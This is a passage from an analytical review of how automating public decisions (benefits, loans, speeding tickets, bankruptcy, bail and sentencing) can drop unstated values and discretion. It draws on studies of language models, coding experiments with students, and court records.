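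More detailed guidance may not help. Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles conflict less often but cover fewer cases, and that adding principles to fill the gaps creates new conflicts. They compared pairs of chatbot answers against a list of 21 principles. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers.

### Values known through practice

Staff sometimes serve a value well without being able to say how. Nyrup makes a similar point about scientists, arguing that some of their knowledge consists of know-how and habits, and that spelling it out may distort it. An experienced benefits officer may recognise when a claimant has answered "yes" without understanding the question. If asked for a rule, the officer might suggest watching for long pauses, but this would miss people who answer quickly to hide their confusion.

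Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes the hide, an old English unit of land defined as enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so a king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same living, which ten acres each would not have done. But only people who knew the local soil and weather could say how big a hide was, so distant officials could not administer it. Nguyen, following the historian Theodore Porter, argues that centralised government therefore favours measures like the acre, which are easier to manage but contain less information. Similarly, a rule requiring a thirty-minute interview is easier to administer than one requiring a proper hearing, but it doesn't capture how much of a hearing each case needs.

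People also revise their values as they act on them. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of completing harder climbs, was miserable, and flourished only after making graceful climbing his aim. An office might likewise interview claimants to collect facts and gradually discover that claimants care most about knowing that somebody has read their file. Officers can adjust as they learn this, but software will follow the old specification until someone rewrites it.

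### Agreement without a shared purpose

People may agree on a policy only because nobody has said exactly what it is for. Diane Coyle (2020), in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, argues that many policies are compromises between people with different goals, and that these compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". Coyle also argues that an algorithm needs a precisely specified objective. Automating such a policy therefore forces people to decide exactly what it is for.

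Coyle's example is emergency lending to businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The money could go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. A government can set criteria for a loan scheme without choosing between these aims. But Coyle argues that automating the decision requires it to specify an objective, such as saving jobs, maximising repayments or giving each equal weight.

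Suppose a scheme can afford one more loan, and two firms meet its criteria. One employs 100 people and has a 60 per cent chance of repaying. The other employs 20 and has a 95 per cent chance. The larger firm is the better choice for saving jobs, and the smaller one for maximising repayment. If the designers weight the two goals equally, the choice still depends on how they put jobs and repayment on a common scale. If they score jobs out of 100 and average the result with the chance of repayment, the larger firm wins by 0.8 to 0.575. If they score jobs out of 1,000, because some applicants employ that many people, the smaller firm wins by 0.485 to 0.35. Once the rule is written down, people who had supported the scheme for different reasons would be able to see whose reason had taken priority.

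Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in a legal dispute often agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect. Coyle makes a similar point about sentencing guidelines, which people can accept whether they think justice is about retribution or rehabilitation. With an objective function, people must instead settle the abstract aim first and then accept whatever particular decisions follow from it.

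Some agreements leave the details open instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention the slogan "we are the 99%", which brought together people with grievances about debt, housing and wages, and the loosely worded clauses that let rival states sign the same treaty. Detailed rules would break up such coalitions, but they would not harm the agreements Sunstein describes, in which people agree on the details.

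Coyle's argument therefore applies to software that predicts or maximises an outcome, because somebody has to choose the outcome. Coyle's leading case is the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020. It was meant to prevent grade inflation, an aim the government had not announced beforehand. The argument doesn't apply to software that checks applications against the loan scheme's written criteria, because developers can write it without taking a position on jobs or repayment. It also doesn't apply to software that imitates past lending decisions, because developers only need to measure how closely it matches those decisions, and nobody has to say what the decisions were for. Coyle also makes an exception for decisions in which everyone wants the same thing, as when a bank and its customers want to stop fraud.

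### What a process does besides producing a result

Disagreements about purpose can also surface when an institution finds a quicker way to produce the same document. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, identify three reasons why it matters how a text was produced. The process can provide evidence about the writer, form the writer's skill or judgement, or give the text its standing. Writing a court judgment does all three. The judgment is evidence that the judge considered both sides' arguments, composing it makes the judge deliberate, and it has authority because it came from an authorised judge through the proper procedure. A language model might draft an equally well-worded judgment without doing any of these.

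As long as one practice serves several functions, nobody has to say which of them matters. For example, US courts require agencies to justify their regulations in detail, a doctrine known as "hard look" review. One theory is that drafting the justification forces an agency to think carefully. Another is that drafting takes so many resources that an agency will do it only for a policy it really values. Supporters of both theories can back the requirement as long as officials do the drafting. Once software can draft the text with little effort, courts have to decide which function they want to preserve. Under the first theory, officials would still need to do the work themselves, but under the second, an agency could show that it values the policy by committing substantial resources in some other way.

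Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour show that older machines had the same effect. In 2011 President Obama, while abroad, authorised the use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures, to sign a bill. Using the autopen was acceptable if a signature only confirms a decision the president has already made, but not if signing in person is part of how a bill becomes law. While presidents signed by hand, nobody had to choose between these views. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion, which held that a president can delegate the signing but not the decision.

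Institutions usually try to repair such losses, but Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect the repairs to favour functions that are easiest to see or have powerful defenders. Teachers, employers and judges notice immediately when they can no longer learn anything about a writer from a text, and they can often change the procedure. Lost skill mainly affects novices and may take years to show. An oral exam, for example, restores the evidence of what students know but doesn't give them practice in writing an argument. An institution may also come to equate a practice with its most visible product. Hospitals are adopting AI scribes to produce clinical notes more efficiently, but writing a note also makes a trainee doctor pull scattered information together and commit to an assessment.

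The same could happen to refusal letters in the benefits office. An officer who has to write out the reasons for a refusal may realise halfway through that the evidence is weak, which is a corollary value of the letter. If a language model writes the letters instead, a tribunal that wants proof that an officer read the file can demand a record of the documents the officer opened, but it has less reason to ask whether officers still have second thoughts.

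Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour offer this as a prediction. They cite employers who have replaced cover letters with interviews and work trials, and colleges that have moved to oral exams, but they do not measure how often repairs favour evidence over other functions. People can also defend less visible functions, as mathematicians have publicly done for the understanding that comes from working on problems, though few professions have defenders as prominent as Fields Medal winners.

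### When a measure replaces the value

Staff may still hold a value that software omits and be able to speak up for it, but Nguyen describes how they can lose the value too. In *value capture*, a person or group with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning.

Nguyen's main example is the *US News and World Report* ranking of law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking existed, applicants often read about each school's mission, visited, and thought about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that the aim was to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest ranked. Schools with a distinctive mission, such as serving poor local communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants,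 and most gave up the mission. According to Nguyen, the administrators may have kept their values and merely responded to incentives, while many of the students came to care about the ranking itself.

The distinction affects whether a value can recover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a builder paid for speed stops being courteous, but would be courteous again if the owner dropped the bonus. A builder who had come to think of speed as good workmanship might not be. Officers in the benefits office might likewise start by using the number of closed cases as a rough guide and come to judge their own work by it, while still saying that they cared about claimants. Nguyen calls this application capture. If a programmer then asked them what a new system should preserve, they might not think to mention the hearing.

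People can use a measure without being captured by it, as when someone counts steps to get fit, checks after a few months whether it has helped, and stops if it hasn't. But Nguyen doubts that institutions can solve the problem by finding better metrics. A large institution needs measures that every branch applies in the same way and that managers can add up, so a branch can't adapt them to what it learns about its own claimants.

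The examples show that value capture happens, but they don't involve decision software. Nguyen also does not claim that value capture is always bad. People often welcome it because a clear target motivates them. If officers had been ignoring claimants altogether, value capture by a crude measure of courtesy could be an improvement.

### The case for stating aims

Unstated aims can do harm as well. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges*, note that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been implicit and obscured. They suggest that as the use of machine learning in policy spreads, the public may have to debate how much weight each objective gets. Voters can object to a published government formula in which jobs count twice as much as repayment, but they may never find out if loan officers make the same trade-off privately.

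Stating the aims can also lead to better decisions. Coyle cites a model of bail in the United States in which an algorithm's decisions would cut the prison population by 40 per cent without raising the reoffending rate. The algorithm might also refuse bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. Some scholars reply that designers could require equal proportions of different groups to get bail and still do better than judges. Designers can add such a requirement only for an aim that someone has stated.

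A compromise also suits the people who made it, who seldom include benefit claimants or defendants. A claimant can challenge a refusal under a published rule by showing that the office misapplied it or arguing that the rule is unfair, but has much less basis for challenging an officer's judgment that they are undeserving. An instruction to "use compassion" would also allow officers to forgive late forms more readily when the claimant talks like them.

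Buyl and colleagues found signs that people given wide discretion use it erratically. They examined two datasets in which human annotators had picked the better of two chatbot answers, and compared those choices with a list of 21 principles. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, the annotators chose against the principles 29 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. But the datasets were not built around those principles, and a language model judged which answer each principle favoured. Some annotators may have been acting on a value missing from the list, and the figures do not distinguish those choices from careless ones.

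Coyle accepts that openness about aims might eventually be healthy for democracy, but thinks it is naive to expect openness to resolve conflicts where people distrust the police or the welfare system. On this view, institutions should become trustworthy before they automate. But people who distrust an institution may reasonably want to know its aims before they trust it, so publishing those aims could help build trust.

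Stating aims works only for choices that people know they have made. Nyrup thinks that designers who use sales figures to identify good employees can explain why, and others can then challenge them. Such explanations are unlikely to reveal a solution that the system found and the designers did not foresee. One system for classifying skin lesions learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because malignant lesions were more likely to have been photographed next to one. Publishing an objective also draws attention to the values it includes. A formula for jobs and repayment encourages people to argue about those two, and whether applicants had a chance to explain themselves may become even easier to overlook. The case for explicit aims is therefore strongest for conflicts between values that people can already name, especially where officials have power over people who had no part in the compromise.

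### Language models and vague guidance

Much of this argument assumes software that needs a precise definition or a number for everything it considers. The language models of 2025 and 2026 need neither, so vagueness alone no longer keeps a value out of an automated system. An office can tell a model to be considerate to claimants who have recently lost a relative, and the model can follow that instruction without a definition of "considerate" when it writes a letter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that AI companies now train models on deliberately ambiguous written principles, and that online platforms use models to interpret terms such as "hate speech".

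Someone or something still has to decide what the vague words mean in each case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model picks one of several legitimate meanings and bypasses the discussion people would normally use to settle the matter. In an insurance dispute, the US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". It replied with an unqualified yes, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. A judge would ordinarily compare the possible meanings and give reasons that others could criticise or challenge on appeal.

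People often settle ambiguous terms too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ because they do it on a huge scale, because users tend to treat the answer as final, and because there is usually no procedure for contesting it. An institution can provide one by letting claimants appeal a model's reading of a rule as they would an officer's. It can also look for doubtful cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

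A numerical objective also remains in the training of many models, even if the office never writes one. In the method that Buyl and colleagues describe, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, *r*. The probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. Because one score has to cover consideration, accuracy and everything else, the training sets trade-offs between them that nobody has written down and that come from the annotators' choices. Anthropic, for example, largely let the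 workers who compared answers for one of its datasets use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. An office that asks for consideration may therefore get the annotators' idea of it rather than its own officers'.

The rates also vary from model to model. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another, and found that model families differ systematically in their priorities. Models also often disagree when they judge by the same written rules. More capable models should understand instructions better, but they still can't tell which of two reasonable priorities an office prefers if the office has never decided.

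Plain-language guidance helps least with values that people know through practice. If a good interviewer cannot put into words what they do, they cannot write it into a model's instructions, though the model might learn some of it from recordings, if the office made any. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) argues that public agencies should be required to build LLM tools around staff discretion, including expertise and value judgements, because high-stakes work such as child welfare is inherently uncertain.

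A language model could apply the criteria of Coyle's loan scheme, including the loosely worded ones, without anyone declaring whether the aim was to save jobs or get the money back. But doubtful cases would still need a decision. Among a hundred loan officers, some would favour jobs and others repayment, so each aim would prevail some of the time. A single model might favour the same aim in every case. Nearly all the doubtful loans could then be decided against the other aim, even though nothing in the instructions ruled against it.

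## Experiments on turning rules and judgement into code

Several researchers have run experiments comparing how different people turned the same rule into software, or how judges and a language model handled the same case.

### Unwritten tolerance in a speed limit

A speed limit seems about as easy to automate as a law can be. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers with no legal training each write a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers worked separately, using the same speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the same list of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks.

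For a single hour-long drive, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every reading above the speed limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

One group of programmers had to apply "the letter of the law", and some of its members found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Other programmers also had a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and some of them heard it explained aloud. Shay and colleagues recommend careful specifications and rigorous testing, because otherwise each programmer's own reading of the law ends up in the code.

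Two unwritten practices account for much of the difference. Police officers usually ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. They also take one speed-gun reading and write one ticket, whereas a car's computer takes readings continuously, so the programmers had to decide where one offence ended and the next began. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report of the researchers' talk, describes the choice between punishing every violation and following the intent of the law by tolerating minor ones.

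An imaginary drive shows how much these choices matter. The limit is 55 miles per hour and the computer records the car's speed once a second. The car drifts up to 58 for 40 seconds on a downhill stretch, slows down, and later reaches 63 for 20 seconds while overtaking.

| Rule in the program | Tickets | Unwritten practice it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 55 | 60 | None |
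| One ticket for each continuous stretch above 55 | 2 | Treating a stretch of speeding as one offence |
| One ticket for each stretch above 60 | 1 | The same, and ignoring up to 5 mph |
| One ticket for each stretch above 65 | 0 | The same, and ignoring up to 10 mph |

As on the downhill stretch, hills in the experiment pushed the Prius over the speed limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it. A program with no margin would have fined the driver for a speed they could not fully control.

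Police often ignore small excesses over the speed limit, and they can also reduce a driver's fine by writing down a lower speed than they measured. In Florida, nearly a third of all speeding citations are for exactly nine miles per hour over the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators passed some laws assuming, without saying so, that enforcement would be lenient. If a legislature set a speed limit of 55 mph because it expected the police to act at about 62, software that enforces 55 makes the law stricter than the legislature intended.

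This kind of tolerance is easy to code once somebody thinks of it. Hartzog and colleagues mention that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and a speed camera can have a similar margin. But none of the students' programs could have excused a driver for a good reason, such as rushing to a hospital, because their data contained only speeds and limits.

The experiment shows how much can depend on who writes the program, but not what a police force would end up with, because a force would choose one program and would soon get complaints from drivers who received 60 tickets for one journey.

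### How a vague law became a strict one

A tolerance of 5 miles per hour is a single number, but much of the leniency in law rests on phrases that nobody has reduced to a number. A well-known example is "undue hardship" in US bankruptcy law. Bankruptcy frees people from many debts, but they still have to pay child support and debts that arose from fraud. They also have to repay student loans, unless repayment would impose undue hardship on them and their dependents. Judges decide what qualifies in each case.

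In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn this part of the law into an online tool that questions debtors and tells them whether the law applies to their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience. The teams had up to five hours and could search the internet. Escher and colleagues recorded the teams' screens and conversations, then tested the finished tools on invented debtors.

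Most teams got even the clear part of the law wrong. A correct tool had to consider each type of debt separately, since someone may owe both child support and a student loan. Only two of the fifteen tools did this, one from each kind of team. Several teams built their tools on the belief that fraudsters could escape their debts by enrolling in school. Other teams' tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that a student loan might be forgiven.

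The law students understood the law better, but much of what they knew was left out of the code. They usually wrote an outline or a flowchart, which the computer scientist treated as final. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The computer scientist replied that any problem must lie in the written questions, and the pair left the tool as it was. A similar loss can happen in government. According to *Catala* (2021), a paper that proposes a programming language for statutes, lawyers in French agencies write a detailed specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute.

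The teams' treatment of "undue hardship" bears most directly on unwritten values. Most US courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made an honest effort to repay. Some courts use a more lenient test that considers all the debtor's circumstances. None of the nine computer science teams used either test, although three had come across the stricter one online. Six simply asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law that concerns hardship to employers. One left the exception out, so its tool reported that no student loan could ever be forgiven.

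All six teams with a law student recognised that the phrase was vague. One told users to consult a lawyer. The other five made the courts' tests harsher by making them more precise. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people with incomes above it. One tool asked whether the debtor would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing for small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet.

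None of these teams had set out to be tough on debtors. The law students believed a computer needs sharp categories, so they chose the readings of the law that supplied them. One explained that his team preferred the stricter test because it was much more specific. This cause differs from the one in the economic models, in which a value disappears because it competes with something the system rewards. These tools had no score to maximise, and leniency would have required no trade-off.

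A precise rule can also be generous, such as one that forgives the loans of anyone with an income below twice the poverty line. Escher and colleagues accept that codification could in principle make rules too harsh or too generous, and they suggest further research on whether it tends towards harshness. Five teams working on one phrase are too few to establish a tendency. The participants were also students who had only a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their legal software over decades.

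The law students' belief about computers has also become less true since they took part in 2021. Every team had users click buttons, tick boxes or choose from a list, and none considered letting debtors describe their situation in their own words. Language models can now work with such descriptions and with vague phrases, so a debtor's chances might depend on what influences the model's output.

### What moves judges and what moves a model

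Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Someone who cared only about the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant was portrayed.

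GPT-4o behaved this way. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Law students also took part in the earlier experiment, and their decisions resembled the model's, so not everyone responds to sympathy when deciding a legal case. Judges may learn to do so through years on the bench, or the people who become judges may already differ from other lawyers. If judges learn it from experience, an institution would find it hard to teach it to software through written materials, since law students have also read a great deal of law.

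Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Language models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which can differ from what led the judge to the decision. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant may still write an opinion that discusses only precedent. Software that imitates people may therefore not always pick up their implicit values. A model trained on benefits officers' written reasons rather than their decisions might learn only the deadline and miss their habit of forgiving a first late form.

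A later experiment on "choice of law", or deciding which place's law governs a dispute, had a similar result. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Posner thinks this strength may also be a weakness, and asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. The researchers defined an error as a departure from the law, but where the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the standard allows.

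Neither experiment shows that the judges' decisions were better. Sympathy can be a form of mercy, but it can also reward defendants whose lawyers portray them well, and the war crimes case varied only how the defendant was portrayed. The judges also faced no real defendant and no risk that a higher court would overturn them. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might respond better to an instruction to take sympathy into account.

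*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that judges chose. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The paper treats closeness to the average as a sign of accuracy, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence.

The comparison favours sentences near the average. Suppose three judges read the same file and choose 1, 3 and 8 years. The average is 4 years, and their sentences differ from it by 3, 1 and 4 years. A model that chose 5 years would differ by only 1, less than the judges' average difference of about 2.7. If all three judges had been lenient because the defendant was young, the average would be lower, and a model that matched it would preserve their leniency. But if only the first judge saw a reason for mercy, that judge's sentence would count as inaccurate, however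 good the reason was.

### A written penalty in place of a norm

The losses described so far occurred while someone was writing a program or training a model. A new rule can also change how the people subject to it behave. The best-known evidence for this comes from day-care centres in Israel and involves no software. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. The centres had no fine for this, so they relied largely on parents' consideration for the staff.

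*A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini, tested what would happen if day-care centres made parents' lateness a formal offence. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary describes ten private centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine and later withdrew it, while four served as a control group. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late parents for four weeks before the fine began and kept it in place for twelve. The number of late parents rose significantly under the fine, contrary to what ordinary reasoning about deterrence predicts, and didn't fall again after the fine ended.

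The title refers to one explanation, that the fine worked like a price and turned the extra care into a commodity, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put it in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could think of themselves as customers. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can change what people know. Before the fine, a parent might have wondered whether the centre would eventually refuse to take a child whose parents were always late. The fine gave parents reason to think that lateness would cost only money.

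Both explanations can account for why lateness did not fall after the fine was removed. Parents who had come to see extra care as a service might go on using it when it became free again, and parents who had learned that the centre was not very strict would not forget this. But an institution would need to respond differently in each case. If parents had lost their sense of obligation, the centres would have had to rebuild it, but if they had only learned that the penalty was mild, a harsher one might have been enough.

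The way an institution introduces a rule may also matter. When a French city fined parents who were late to its municipal day-care centres, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, rather than by its cost. The fine depended on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the city did all of this at once, it is unclear which measure made the difference.

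An institution that automates its decisions often has to publish rules that staff used to apply quietly. Suppose the benefits office programs its system to accept forms up to 14 days late. Claimants who had hurried to meet the deadline out of respect for the officers might start treating the fourteenth day as the real deadline. The office might then abolish the extra days, but the officers' old practice of forgiving an occasional late form would be harder to bring back. The day-care study makes this plausible, though a benefits claimant has much more to lose than a parent who pays a small charge.

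### Chances to correct a mistake

Organisations can often fix their mistakes, but most of these experiments ended before anyone had the chance. They do contain some evidence about who would notice a mistake. Robohub reports that when Shay and colleagues asked their programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, they said no, except for one who said yes on condition that she could build in a secret exception for herself. The programmers could easily see that their code was too strict once they imagined receiving the tickets.

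The computer scientists in the bankruptcy experiment were more confident. Fifteen of the 19 were willing to let court clerks without legal training use their tool to decide real cases, although nearly all the tools were wrong. All six law students refused, but four of them would have put their tool on a public website to advise people without a lawyer. Mistakes might be harder to discover there. Unlike a driver with 60 tickets, a debtor who is wrongly told that a loan can't be forgiven may not realize that something has gone wrong and may keep paying.

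Closer cooperation seemed to make people more cautious. Only two of the computer scientists who worked with a law student discussed the law at length with their partner, and both refused to let their tools decide cases. One was on the only mixed team whose tool handled the three kinds of debt correctly. In another team, the law student spent less than a minute explaining the statute, and the programmer was happy for the tool to replace a judge. With so few teams, this may be chance, or the more careful people may have chosen to talk longer.

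A real agency would have safeguards that the teams lacked, such as professional testers, experienced caseworkers and courts that could overrule it. It might also have reasons to ignore a problem, such as a tight budget or a minister who had promised savings. Experiments with students can't show whether the safeguards would outweigh those reasons.

The day-care study is the only one of these experiments in which real organisations changed a rule and then changed it back. But the centres withdrew the fine because the experiment required it. A manager who wanted parents to be punctual again could also have explained how lateness affected the teachers, or asked the worst offenders to find another centre. The study shows that abolishing a bad rule may not be enough to restore the norm it replaced, but it did not test whether adding such efforts would restore it.

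## Court records on what judges weigh besides risk

Working judges leave a long record of decisions about real defendants, which the experiments with students and simulated cases could not provide. Researchers can compare these decisions with what an algorithm would have recommended for the same people. If judges keep departing from its recommendations in the same direction, they may be misjudging the cases, or they may care about something the algorithm's objective leaves out.

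### Two explanations for one decision

Suppose a judge has to decide whom to hold in jail until trial, and detains a defendant when

*p* × *m* > *d*,

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court, *m* is the harm if that happens, and *d* is the harm that detention does. Let *m* be 1. A 19-year-old has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, and a 45-year-old has a 20 per cent chance. An algorithm that sets *d* at 0.25 for everyone would detain the 19-year-old and release the 45-year-old.

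The judge does the opposite. Perhaps the judge also puts the harm of detention at 0.25 for both defendants but mixes up their risks. Or perhaps the judge knows the risks but thinks jail does more harm to a teenager, so that *d* is 0.35 for the 19-year-old and 0.15 for the 45-year-old. The court record would look the same in either case.

The extra harm to the teenager is an *omitted payoff*, something the human decision-maker cares about that is missing from both the algorithm's objective and the comparison between human and algorithm. A researcher who overlooks it will count mercy as a mistake and overestimate the potential gains from automation. The judge may also have information the algorithm lacks, for example that the defendant's mother has come to court and promised to bring him back.

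This method can only detect values that change decisions. Records from the benefits office might show that officers accepted late forms more often from bereaved claimants, but not that they gave anyone a fair hearing.

### Bail in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on the records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would return to court. State law told judges to consider only that question, so their official aim was unusually narrow.

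Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing judges, who received their cases more or less at random. The most lenient fifth released nearly 25 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth. The researchers started with the defendants released by lenient judges, because their behaviour was on record. They then used the algorithm to hypothetically detain the riskiest of these defendants until the release rate fell to that of the stricter judges, and compared the results with those judges' actual results.

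One of their simulations suggests that the algorithm could have cut crime, which here chiefly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without more people being jailed, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

The researchers knew that judges might have been pursuing other aims, but two possible ones could not explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge might release someone who is likely to miss court in order to keep a cell for someone who is likely to be violent, but the algorithm's simulated decisions reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. A judge might also accept more missed court dates to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black defendants, but the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

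Checks like these work for one aim at a time, and only for aims that someone has thought of and can measure. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also points out that comparing one algorithm with all the judges together assumes that judges' preferences don't depend on who the defendant is, and that every judge has the same preferences and equally good private information. A judge who hated to jail teenagers would violate the first assumption.

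### A risk score for sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's records show more about such preferences because judges there saw a risk score and chose whether to act on it. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free enough prison beds, it set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and a new Sentencing Commission designed a tool to select them. Courts across the state started using the tool in July 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used the state's sentencing records to study its effects.

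The tool was a checklist that assigned points to facts about an offender. To build it, the Commission examined the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in adult jail or prison five or more times added only nine. Other points depended on the offence, criminal record, gender, employment and marital status.

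A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the form. If the total fell below a cutoff, the cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment", usually probation or a short jail term instead of prison. Judges could ignore this advice. They could also divert a defendant who scored above the cutoff, but had to give a written reason.

The tool therefore counted youth against defendants, whereas courts have long counted it in their favour. The usual reasons are that young people are impulsive and easily influenced, which makes them less to blame, and that many of them grow out of crime. Leniency toward young offenders is partly written into law. Every US state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, usually 18, and some states have special rules for offenders in their early twenties. Such leniency may even be part of a sentencing court's official mission, since the court is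 supposed to consider blame and rehabilitation as well as future crime, but the tool's objective did not include it.

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether judges paid attention to the tool, using a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it. One point on a checklist hardly changes how dangerous someone is, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. They also checked that age, race and offence did not jump there, as they might have if officials had adjusted scores to get the result they wanted.

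Defendants just below the tool's cutoff for recommending diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges across the state diverted only 44 per cent of the people it recommended for diversion. One Virginia judge, talking to other researchers, likened using risk assessment to consulting psychics.

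### The effect on young defendants

Sentences can change for many reasons, so comparing young defendants' sentences before and after July 2002 would prove little about the tool's effect. Stevenson and Doleac used a *triple-difference* design, which makes three comparisons at once, comparing sentences before and after the tool arrived, between defendants who were eligible for a score and those who were not, and between defendants under 23 and older ones. The made-up percentages below show how it works.

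| Defendants | Jailed before | Jailed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23, eligible for a score | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Older, eligible for a score | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Under 23, not eligible | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Older, not eligible | 55 | 56 | +1 |

Among eligible defendants, young defendants did 5 points worse than older ones. They also did 1 point worse among defendants who never received a score, which the tool can't have caused. Subtracting this leaves an effect of 4 points. The method assumes that, without the tool, the gap between young and old would have changed by the same amount among eligible defendants as among those who never received a score.

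In the real data, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the length of their sentences by about 12 per cent. An online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) repeats the calculation for different periods and comparison groups. The estimates range from 3.9 to 4.9 points for incarceration and from roughly 10 to 16 per cent for sentence length, although the effect on length could be due to chance when only two years of data are used. The difference in time served is a little under a month, for a group whose average sentence had been just under nine months.

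Virginia had introduced the tool to spare people from jail, but it didn't reduce incarceration overall. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning, and they became harsher with defendants who didn't receive one. Young defendants often didn't. Among defendants facing the same recommended sentence, people under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older people to be rated low-risk.

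### What would have happened if judges had followed the score

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated sentencing by algorithm. They kept everyone below the cutoff out of jail and gave everyone above it a sentence based only on their score and the sentence in the state's guidelines. Compared with older defendants, young people's chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points, and their sentences would have become 53 per cent longer (about 45 per cent, according to a later passage of the 2019 paper). The actual increase in incarceration was 4 points, so judges' discretion seems to have prevented almost three-quarters of the increase the algorithm would have caused.

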